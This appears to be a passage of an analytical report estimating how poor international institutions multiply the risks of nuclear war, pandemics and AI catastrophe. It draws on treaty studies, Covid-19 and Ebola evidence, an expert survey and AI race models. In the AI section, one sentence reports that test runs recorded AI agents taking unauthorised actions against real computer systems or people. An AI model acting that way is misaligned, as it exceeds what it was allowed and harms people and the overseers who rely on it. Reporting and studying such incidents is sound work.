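No one can yet tell whether the end of the treaty has made war more likely. In the invented example, the chance of nuclear war over a century is 4% with sound institutions and 8% with poor ones. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the chance of ten months without a nuclear war is 99.97% with sound institutions and 99.93% with poor ones, so the absence of nuclear war since February is almost no evidence either way. Even twenty years without one would be weak evidence, because the chances of that are 99.2% and 98.3%.

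Rivalry is a common cause here too, since the war in Ukraine helped destroy the treaty and also makes nuclear war more likely. Other institutions are changing at the same time. The Shenzhen declaration also included a promise to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The security analyst Jonathan Eyal, quoted in The Korea Times, found this "pushback against international norms and courts" the declaration's most interesting feature. If the risk of war does rise, it will be hard to tell which of these changes was responsible.

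Assessors can learn something sooner from earlier steps in the causal chain, such as how many warheads the United States and Russia deploy. Both could load extra warheads onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. If they add very few over the next several years, the limits were probably not holding them back, which would make New START another treaty that required little beyond what its parties would have done anyway. If they add many, the limits may have mattered, but an American increase could also be a response to China's growing arsenal. Before the numbers arrive, assessors should write down how large an American increase they would expect from the growth of China's arsenal alone.

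The next step in that chain is also uncertain. More warheads would probably make a nuclear war deadlier, but it is less clear whether they would make one more likely. The loss of inspections might affect the likelihood more, because each side would have to guess at the other's forces in a crisis.

### A cautious range

The evidence from arms control is strongest for one narrow link, the NPT's effect on how many states try to build nuclear weapons. There is no agreed estimate of that effect, so any range needs an assumption. Suppose a simple comparison found that states outside the treaty were four times as likely as members to start a programme. If selection explained between 31% and 95% of the excess, as it did for the IMF's article, the true multiplier would be between about 1.2 and 3.1.

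That estimate uses a correction from a treaty about money, which may not apply well to arms control, and the four is only a guess. The lower end should go down to 1, because seven of the 13 studies of the NPT found mixed results or no clear relationship. The upper end could be too low if the treaty also reassures countries that never joined. It seems reasonable to say that a state without nuclear weapons is 1 to 3 times as likely to pursue them without the treaty as with a working one. For biological weapons, where the treaty has no inspections, the evidence doesn't clearly support a factor above 1.

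The multiplier for nuclear war itself must be smaller, because most of the danger may come from states that already have the weapons. Suppose that a quarter of the risk comes from countries that might acquire them in future, and that this quarter rises in proportion to the number of countries that try. Losing the treaty would then multiply the total risk of nuclear war by between 1 and 1.5:

0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 1

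0.75 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5

This estimate covers only the chance that a war starts, and only the part of that chance that comes from weapons spreading to new states. It leaves out limits on existing arsenals, hotlines, mediation during a war and food aid after one. The invented example gave nuclear war a multiplier of 2. Proliferation alone could account for that only if half of the risk came from new nuclear states and the treaty's effect were at the top of its range. Otherwise, the rest would have to come from arrangements like New START, whose effect on the chance of war nobody has measured.

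## Estimating the effect from pandemic response

Nuclear wars are too rare to count, but outbreaks of disease happen every year, and researchers have modelled the most recent pandemic country by country. Pandemics also allow an assessor to split the multiplier into parts. International institutions have to detect a new disease, alert governments to it, and share vaccines and other countermeasures if it spreads anyway. Detection and alert mainly affect the chance that an outbreak becomes a pandemic, while sharing mainly affects how many people the pandemic kills:

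expected deaths = P(an outbreak becomes a pandemic) × deaths if it does

If poor institutions multiplied the probability by 1.3 and the deaths by 1.15, they would multiply expected deaths by about 1.5, the figure for pandemics in the invented example.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the fullest chronology of early 2020. It is the report of a review requested by WHO's member states and led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

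News of the disease reached WHO quickly once doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases of pneumonia. They sent a sample to a private laboratory on 24 December 2019, and on 30 December the city's health commission warned local hospitals. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from an email from Taiwan's disease-control agency, an alert on a website that tracks outbreaks, and a public bulletin that its China office saw. It alerted every government on 5 January. The virus may have been spreading for weeks before anyone noticed, but a stronger WHO would probably not have found it much sooner, because WHO relies on hospitals and laboratories that it does not run.

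The longer delays came afterwards:

| Interval | Length | What the world was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 20 January | 20 days | Public confirmation from China that the virus passed between people |
| 22 to 30 January | 8 days | WHO's declaration of an international emergency |
| 30 January to 11 March | 41 days | Strong measures by most governments |

WHO can declare an emergency only if an outbreak meets two of four conditions, such as being unusual or carrying a significant risk of international spread. The Independent Panel thought that Covid-19 probably met enough of them by 22 January. But the expert committee that advises WHO's Director-General could not agree that week, and he declared the emergency only on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

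If cases double every five days, a delay of eight days multiplies them by about 3, and a delay of 20 days by 16. The same multipliers do not apply to deaths, because if nobody contains the virus, an alarm eight days earlier leads to much the same epidemic. The delay affects the final death toll mainly if it makes the world miss its chance to contain the virus, or leaves hospitals less time to prepare.

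According to Medical Xpress (2021), the panel itself thought the world might have ended up in the same place even without the eight-day delay, given how little most countries did after the alarm was raised. It called February 2020 a "lost month". Governments did not grasp the threat, and while they were unsure how serious it was, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting.

A minority of governments acted early, and they fared much better. South Korea, Thailand and New Zealand received the same warning as everyone else, so the warning was clear enough for a government that was ready to act. The panel thinks memories of an earlier epidemic, SARS, helped in Asia.

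WHO advised that the virus might pass between people, but the panel argues that it should have told governments to assume that it did until there was evidence otherwise. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs outbreak reporting, encourage WHO to be cautious in its warnings. They require it to seek verification from the affected country, keep some information confidential and avoid unnecessary disruption to travel and trade.

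China's government had better information than WHO and released it slowly. There were signs by the end of December that the virus was spreading between people. In early January, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about the virus. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports the panel's interim finding that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures more forcefully that month. The panel made a similar criticism of every other country that had a likely case by the end of January.

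### Ebola in West Africa

There is a stronger case for blaming WHO for the Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013. Laboratories identified the virus in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. More than 11,000 people eventually died. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts whom WHO appointed, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration.

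The scale of the epidemic was clear by May or June, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, and WHO ignored warnings from its own staff and from Médecins Sans Frontières. It was also reluctant to repeat 2009, when critics accused it of raising a false alarm over H1N1 influenza. About two months of the delay therefore look avoidable. Cases were doubling roughly every three or four weeks that summer, so they grew roughly four- to sevenfold in two months. An earlier declaration would have prevented fewer cases than this growth implies, because cases kept rising for weeks after the actual declaration while aid agencies built clinics and found staff.

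WHO's members had also left it poorly equipped. Mandatory contributions covered less than a quarter of its programme budget, voluntary donations covered the rest, and it had no core funds for emergencies. By November 2014 only 64 countries said they had the surveillance and response capacities that the International Health Regulations require. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not replied.

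Nearly a quarter of WHO's members broke the regulations by imposing travel bans or similar measures that WHO had not recommended. Such measures also affect detection, because a government that expects to lose trade and tourism if it reports an outbreak has a reason not to report it. Some state secrecy therefore results from weak international institutions, since nobody can enforce the rule that would protect countries that report outbreaks. The interim panel suggested insurance payments for countries that report promptly.

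WHO has become better at raising the alarm since then. It set up a new emergencies programme in 2016, and in the 2026 Ebola outbreak it promptly declared an emergency once a laboratory had identified the virus.

### Why SARS stopped

SARS, which is caused by a close relative of the Covid-19 virus, emerged in southern China in November 2002. China's government hid the size of the outbreak for months, and WHO didn't issue a global alert until 12 March 2003, nearly four months after the first known cases. WHO responded faster to Covid-19, declaring a formal emergency less than two months after the first known cases in December 2019. Yet health workers had contained SARS by July 2003, without a vaccine, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

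The alert was slower for SARS than for Covid-19, yet only Covid-19 became a pandemic. Differences between the viruses explain this much better than the speed of the alert does. People with SARS rarely infected anyone before they felt ill, and they were most infectious around the second week, when many were already in hospital. Isolating the sick and tracing their contacts was therefore enough to end the epidemic. People with Covid-19 often spread it before they had symptoms, or without ever having any.

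WHO probably helped contain SARS as well. It warned against travel to affected cities without clear legal authority to do so, and its leader, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China. A laboratory network that WHO coordinated identified the virus within weeks. Partly because of SARS, governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 and required countries to report any potential international emergency. The Independent Panel later found these rules too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. More formal rules can thus improve one of an institution's functions, such as gathering information, while hindering another.

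### The eradication of smallpox

In 1967, when WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox, the disease was still killing roughly two million people a year. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

Smallpox eradication is the best evidence that an international institution can remove a hazard completely. A vaccine had existed since 1796, and rich countries had already used it to eliminate the disease at home, so the lack of a vaccine cannot explain why smallpox persisted elsewhere. Freeze-dried vaccine and a simpler needle helped in the 1960s, but someone still had to organise vaccination and surveillance in the countries where the virus remained.

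WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria began in 1955 and failed. Smallpox infects only humans and produces an obvious rash, and one vaccination gives long protection. Malaria had no vaccine, and the mosquitoes that carry it evolved resistance to the insecticides that the campaign depended on. WHO therefore had an enormous effect on smallpox but a limited one on malaria in the same period. A single multiplier for "pandemics" would average over diseases that differ this much.

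### Dividing responsibility

For Covid-19, the most important cause was probably the virus's ability to spread before symptoms appeared. The next most important was the slow response of national governments, including China's in January 2020 and most others' in February, followed by WHO's hesitation. For Ebola in 2014, WHO deserves far more of the blame, because the disease was containable and the organisation had months of warning.

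This ranking is a judgement about which change would have prevented the most deaths. It does not assign each cause a share of the deaths, because a faster alarm about Covid-19 would have achieved little if governments had still waited until March to act, and governments willing to act sooner would still have needed an alarm.

The comparison also relies on a few famous outbreaks and leaves out those that were stopped early, so it probably makes the alert system look worse than it is.

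### Who received the vaccines

By April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medicines or medical supplies, according to the Independent Panel, and no international stockpile was large enough to fill the gap. Governments tried to avoid the same problem with vaccines by creating COVAX, a scheme to buy doses jointly and distribute them fairly. WHO ran it with the vaccine alliance Gavi and CEPI, which funds vaccine research.

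COVAX had hoped to deliver about two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered roughly half that, and it did not approach two billion until 2023. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) attributes the shortfall to constrained supply, which worsened because some countries obtained a larger share, manufacturers missed contractual obligations, and doses arrived unpredictably or close to expiry. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, also held back exports in 2021 while its own epidemic was at its worst. COVAX was weak mostly because it had to wait behind governments that could pay more and sooner.

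Watson and colleagues estimated how many deaths this caused. They built a model of 185 countries and territories that moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. For each country, they found the transmission rate over time that best reproduced its deaths. They then ran the model again without vaccines, keeping the same underlying transmission, and counted the extra deaths.

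Using excess deaths (deaths above those expected in normal years), researchers estimated that 31.4 million people would have died of Covid-19 in the first year of vaccination without vaccines, and that vaccines prevented 19.8 million of those deaths. Deaths would therefore have been about 2.7 times as high without vaccines. People would probably have become more cautious without vaccines, which would make this multiplier too high. It also doesn't measure the effect of global governance, because companies, universities and a few rich governments did most of the work of developing and buying the vaccines.

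The unmet targets are more relevant. COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, while WHO set a target of 40% for every country. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting these targets would have prevented about 157,000 and 599,000 more deaths respectively. Since about 11.6 million people died that year in their model, missing WHO's target multiplied deaths by

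11.6 ÷ (11.6 − 0.6) = 1.05

The effect was larger in low-income countries. About 1.09 million people died there from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, and meeting WHO's target would have saved 200,000 of them, which gives a multiplier of roughly 1.2. Watson and colleagues express the same result as a 111% increase in deaths averted, relative to the 180,000 deaths that vaccines did prevent in those countries.

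Their calculation adds doses in poorer countries without taking them from anyone else. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the total supply fixed. It simulates 152 countries, with people divided into five-year age groups, and compares the real distribution of vaccines with several degrees of sharing. In the fullest version, the world pools all doses from the start of 2021 and divides them according to how many people in each country remain unvaccinated.

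Deaths up to the end of 2021 would then have fallen from 133.1 to about 115.4 per 100,000 people, saving 1.3 million lives:

133.1 ÷ 115.4 = 1.15

Unequal vaccine sharing therefore made the pandemic about 15% deadlier. The figure for the period after vaccines arrived is higher, because the total includes deaths in 2020 that sharing could not have prevented. But the estimate may be too high, because Moore and colleagues assume that poor countries could have delivered the doses and that most people would have accepted them.

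The benefits would have been very uneven. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and risen by 22% in high-income ones, unless rich countries kept their restrictions longer. Giving priority to the oldest people worldwide would have narrowed the gap to a 30% fall in low-income countries and a 16% rise in high-income ones. No existing institution could persuade governments to accept this. The multiplier of 1.15 therefore compares the real world with an ideal one, and a realistic reform would have achieved less.

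Moore and colleagues also ran a version in which countries that shared vaccines relaxed their restrictions more slowly. Deaths fell to 84 per 100,000, which implies a multiplier of almost 1.6. This result is much harder to believe. Part of the gain comes from the restrictions rather than the sharing. Much of the rest comes from the model's assumption that new variants appear only when total infections reach a certain level, so keeping infections low prevents the more contagious Delta variant from emerging. But the earliest known samples of Delta date from October 2020, before any sharing would have begun, so fewer infections might have slowed its spread but could not have prevented it from emerging.

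Their finding about timing is more robust. If rich countries had vaccinated everyone over 40 before sharing doses, most of the benefit would have disappeared, because many poorer countries would already have had large epidemics. Governments would have to agree on sharing doses before a pandemic, when none of them knows whether it will give or receive them.

### The dispute over preparedness scores

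These estimates depend on models, so it would be useful to check them against what happened in countries with better or worse institutions. Researchers have tried this with the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics just before Covid-19 appeared. The United States ranked first but then had one of the highest reported death tolls in the world.

Early studies found that countries rated as better prepared for a pandemic tended to have more Covid-19 deaths per person. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reported a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, between a country's score on the Global Health Security Index and its Covid-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. For WHO's Joint External Evaluation, the correlation was 0.37.

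The result depended on when researchers stopped counting. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, the correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. This is probably because the virus first reached rich countries with busy airports, before doctors knew how to treat it, and hit eastern Europe later.

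Preparedness also affects the data. A country with good laboratories and death registers reports more of its Covid-19 deaths than one without them, and *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found such a pattern. Rich countries also have older populations, and age is the most important risk factor for dying of Covid-19.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in data on 183 countries. They used excess deaths instead of reported ones, and divided each country's total by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in the United States. The correlation between the index and deaths changed from 0.11 to −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their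 age structure. The link remained after they accounted for national income.

There are several reasons for caution. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Some of the researchers work for the organisation that publishes the index. Ledesma and colleagues also checked the 2019 edition, but their main analysis uses the 2021 edition, whose compilers already knew how the first year of the pandemic had gone.

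Among the parts of the index, general government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with deaths, at −0.60. The correlation was −0.12 for real-time disease surveillance, small enough to be due to chance, and 0.05 for compliance with WHO's reporting rules. The index may mainly measure how well a country is run.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) reached a more negative conclusion about preparedness scores. They separated the rate of infection from the chance that an infected person dies, and adjusted each for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as age structure, altitude and season. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested had a meaningful association with either outcome. Infection rates were lower, however, in countries where people trusted the government and,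 especially, one another.

If the association is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%. Low trust would then have multiplied infections by almost 1.7, which is more than unequal vaccine sharing multiplied deaths. But trust may partly reflect honest officials, low inequality or a good health service, and a campaign to increase trust without changing those might achieve little. Bollyky and colleagues also could not explain most of the variation in infection rates, and much of it may have causes nobody has measured.

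The newest test suggests that economic development explains much of the index's apparent success, by both raising scores and lowering mortality. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so the weaker link does not prove that preparedness is useless.

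Even a perfect national score would say little about global institutions. Suppose that a country's death rate depends on its own preparedness and on the quality of WHO:

deaths in country *i* = a − b × (preparedness of country *i*) − c × (quality of WHO)

A comparison between countries can estimate b, because preparedness varies between them, but not c, because every country had the same WHO in 2020. The result would be the same whether a better WHO would have saved nobody or millions. To estimate c, researchers need to compare outbreaks that occurred under different international arrangements, so the few comparisons between SARS, Ebola and Covid-19 are worth making despite their weaknesses.

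### The Pandemic Agreement

The reports on Covid-19 followed many earlier ones. The Independent Panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and found that governments had never carried out most of their recommendations. In The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024), Clark and Sirleaf wrote that change was too slow to make Covid-19 the last pandemic of its kind.

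The largest reform since then is the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force because countries can't ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Under the treaty, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that share.

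Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the annex. After the September round, Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. In November, they committed to finishing in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of governments, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

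The main disagreement is about what poorer countries get in return for their samples and data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal by African governments that pathogen materials and data stay with the country or region that supplied them, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before gaining access. These governments fear that they will otherwise hand over a virus at once and then wait for the vaccine, as many of them did in 2021.

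James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks this gives them little leverage. He points out in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that companies can often get a pathogen or its genetic sequence elsewhere. Covid-19 supports his point, since the virus's sequence became public on 11 January 2020 and vaccine designers started work from it within days. He proposes that governments instead require sharing when they authorise or buy a vaccine, because a company can't avoid that step.

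Pakistan's negotiators reply that finding a sequence somewhere doesn't guarantee prompt, lawful and traceable access to it. They are right, but a company in a hurry might settle for what it can find. The weakness of Love's plan is that the governments with the largest markets have the most power over manufacturers, and in 2021 they used it to supply their own people first.

The United States, the most important of these markets, left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal on the first day of his second term. It had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. The remaining members agreed to raise their mandatory contributions by 20%. The Ebola panel would have welcomed this increase, but it does not fill the gap.

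Researchers will struggle to use the sudden American exit to estimate what WHO achieves, because the US government also cut foreign aid for health at about the same time. If outbreaks are detected more slowly after 2025, either change could be the cause. In the Congolese outbreak, for example, months of unnoticed spread could reflect a poorer WHO, fewer American-funded health workers, or local conditions that predate both changes.

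### From deaths to a multiplier

The best-supported number in this evidence is the effect of vaccine sharing on deaths, a multiplier of about 1.05 to 1.15. The invented example needs a multiplier for the chance of a catastrophe instead. To convert one into the other, an assessor has to know how quickly pandemics become rarer as they become deadlier. If a pandemic that kills twice as many people is half as likely, making every pandemic 15% deadlier also makes it 15% more likely that one will exceed any given death toll. If deadlier pandemics are not that much rarer, this chance increases by less.

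Under the simple assumption, sharing accounts for only part of the 1.5 in the example. Detection and alert would have to account for the rest, a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4. This factor would be right if sound institutions could stop between a quarter and a third of the outbreaks that become pandemics under poor institutions.

That fraction looks possible judging by SARS, but optimistic judging by Covid-19. It also depends on which pathogens an assessor expects. A virus designed to spread silently and released in several cities at once would be harder to contain than either, and it could kill many people before there was a vaccine to share. For pandemics that could kill a tenth of humanity, a multiplier of 1.5 is therefore a guess about detection and alert, and an assessor who wants to rely only on measured effects should use one below 1.2.

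## Putting governance into a model of AI risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited public database of AI risks, treats poor governance as a risk in its own right. It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications, sorted into 24 kinds. These include the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, the loss of privacy, and "governance failure", defined as regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI.

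Many people would say that regulation already lags behind AI, so this entry describes an existing condition, much like the World Economic Forum's "weak or inadequate" institutions in 2011. It also covers both national regulators and international bodies. Others have nevertheless adopted the list. *Unmitigated?* (2026) uses it to sort what the world's largest companies have written about AI risks. It files a warning from the publisher Wolters Kluwer that some vendors may cut corners to stay competitive under "competitive dynamics", the list's name for a race between developers or states.

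### How 272 experts rated governance failure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate all 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, which included governance failure for 155 experts and competitive dynamics for 68.

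For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

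PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the average chance of a catastrophe from governance failure was 14% under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% for governance failure and competitive dynamics. Their figure for competitive dynamics is 16.6%, so the 14% fits as the figure for governance failure.

The meaning of the 14% is less clear. The survey, as MIT FutureTech reproduces it, asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" the named risk. One expert put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, arguing that it is "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing and unsafe deployment. The expert's example was a state that secretly develops autonomous weapons, which then threaten people far from any battlefield. The expert was describing governance failure as a multiplier of other risks, but used this to support a standalone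 probability. Weapons would cause the deaths in this example, and they have their own entry on the list.

Another expert objected to a different question, about who is vulnerable to governance failure, and wrote that governments and regulators are responsible for such failures, not vulnerable to them, because "a failure to govern" does not itself hurt the people who were supposed to govern. A third thought that even AI developers were vulnerable, since each company's employees are at risk from every other company's recklessness. In both answers too, the physical harm comes from something that better governance might have stopped.

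An assessor should therefore not add the 14% to the other 23 figures. Saeri and colleagues point out that entries overlap, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". However, they inconsistently also describe the list as designed to have no overlaps.

They warn as well that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, and that they did not estimate the chance of at least one. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

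1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If the risks were as correlated as possible, the total would be only 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. The ratings are compatible with both totals.

The individual ratings also deserve some scepticism. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters. Specialists may know things the forecasters don't, but people who worry about a risk are also more likely to specialise in it.

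### What the two scenarios imply

Dividing the risk under business as usual by the risk with mitigations gives a rough multiplier for doing nothing new about AI:

| Kind of risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 | 1.6 |
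| AI with unintended goals | 17% | 9% | 8 | 1.9 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 1.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 | 1.8 |

Mitigation would produce falls of about the same size if it removed a fixed amount from every risk, and similar ratios if it multiplied every risk by the same factor. Four of the seven ratios are close to 1.8, which looks more like multiplication. But environmental harm and competitive dynamics start at almost the same level and end at 12% and 7%, so the experts were not assuming a single multiplier. Saeri and colleagues add that larger risks may have fallen further simply because they had more room to fall.

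These ratios cover all "pragmatic mitigations", including safety tests inside companies and national laws, so they don't isolate what global institutions could achieve. The survey's description of the term was also so brief that different experts may have imagined different policies. The invented example uses a multiplier of 1.5 for the effect of poor global governance on AI risk. If the true ratio for all mitigations is 1.8, that leaves only 1.2 for companies and national governments together, because 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. That seems low, given how much of the work happens inside companies. But sound global institutions might do more than the modest efforts in the survey, so 1.8 is not an upper limit.

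The ratio for competitive dynamics needs particular care because racing is one reason companies release systems with dangerous capabilities. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.8 would therefore count the same improvement twice.

The risk of governance failure must have fallen to between 5% and 10%, since every risk stayed above 5% and governance failure was not among the five that stayed above 10%. But the comparison is close to circular for this risk, because a scenario in which governments make effective efforts against AI risks is, more or less by definition, one with less governance failure.

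All of the ratios also come from asking the same experts about both scenarios. Hardly anyone would say that sensible precautions make a catastrophe more likely, so the experts were bound to give lower numbers the second time. The ratios therefore measure how much the experts expect precautions to help, not a difference anyone has yet observed between similar worlds with and without them.

### A causal graph for AI

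The entries on the list make more sense as points along a few causal chains:

rivalry → less safety work → release of a dangerous system → catastrophe

rivalry → weaker verification → less safety work

rivalry → less sharing of incidents → slower response → worse catastrophe

AI companies compete with each other, and so do states. A company that delays a product for more testing may lose customers, while the benefit of the extra safety goes mostly to other people. A government that slows its companies down may fear falling behind a rival's military.

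Rivalry weakens verification because an inspector who checks a competitor's safety work may also learn its secrets. Without inspectors, no company or state can rely on the others' promises, which gives each another reason to hurry.

Sharing incident reports matters because different companies' systems may fail in similar ways. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against real computer systems or people during tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. A developer that hears about such an event quickly can check whether its own systems do the same, rather than having to discover the problem for itself.

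These chains start with competitive dynamics, pass through governance failure, and reach dangerous capabilities near the end. In the survey, each of the three had its own probability of causing a catastrophe. If a company rushed out an uninspected system that helped someone release a deadly virus, an expert could reasonably count that event under all three, and under weapons as well.

AI companies have made the opposite mistake. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy for deciding when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. The policy counted only disasters "directly caused by an AI model", which would leave out a war that grew from an AI arms race. It also treated each model separately, although models that are each safe enough alone might do great damage in combination.

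The narrow definition was practical because a company can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but not how releasing it would affect relations between China and the United States. The definition works for deciding whether to release a model, but using it to estimate the total risk from AI leaves out most of what global governance could affect.

### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how rivalry can reduce safety work. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of safety. If the AI is not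 safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every one of n teams chooses

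safety = μ ÷ (n × e)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins with

safety = lead over the second team ÷ e

again up to 1. The leader can only be as careful as its lead allows, since the second team would otherwise overtake it by taking more risk.

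With μ and e both set to 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. Two teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities each choose a safety level of one half. When they know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages one third.

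This need not contradict Keohane and Martin's view that institutions help by providing information, because the effect depends on what the information is about. News that a rival is close behind encourages a team to hurry, while proof that the rival is keeping to a safety rule could let both teams slow down. An international body that only published rankings of AI capability might therefore do harm.

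The original model contains no safety rule, but one is easy to add. Suppose inspectors can hold all five teams' safety at 0.5 or above, and every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then uses its lead to add safety beyond the required minimum, and the chance of disaster is 34%, compared with 83% without the rule, which is about 2.5 times as high.

If one of the five teams stays outside the agreement, the chance of disaster rises to 55%, because the hold-out can cut corners and wins 69% of the races. The multiplier drops to 1.5, and the agreement loses more than two-fifths of its benefit. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise notes that the world might still be at risk from dangerous AI if one country regulates it and others do not.

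Reducing enmity also helps, though less in this example. If five teams that know each other's capabilities halve their enmity, perhaps by agreeing to share the profits, the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 67%.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they rest on assumptions chosen for convenience. The multipliers are no more reliable, since they would change with different values of μ and e. In the model, there is only one winner and one moment of danger, and more safety always means less speed. In reality, companies release one system after another and fix some of the faults, and customers may prefer a reliable product.

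The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a longer race in which developers copy whichever strategy seems to be working. When the prize can be won soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, so regulation helps under some conditions. When the prize is far off, society can sometimes gain if developers take more risks, which is a fair argument against regulating everything. That argument applies less well to catastrophes, because an accident in the model mainly harms the developer who caused it.

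### Who writes the rules

In the race model, an honest authority sets the safety rules, but in practice the companies in the race help to write them. Saeri and colleagues observe that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, and one of their experts thought that companies that lobby against rules should bear more responsibility for governance failure. Another warned that the largest companies can also set standards informally, because everyone else uses their products.

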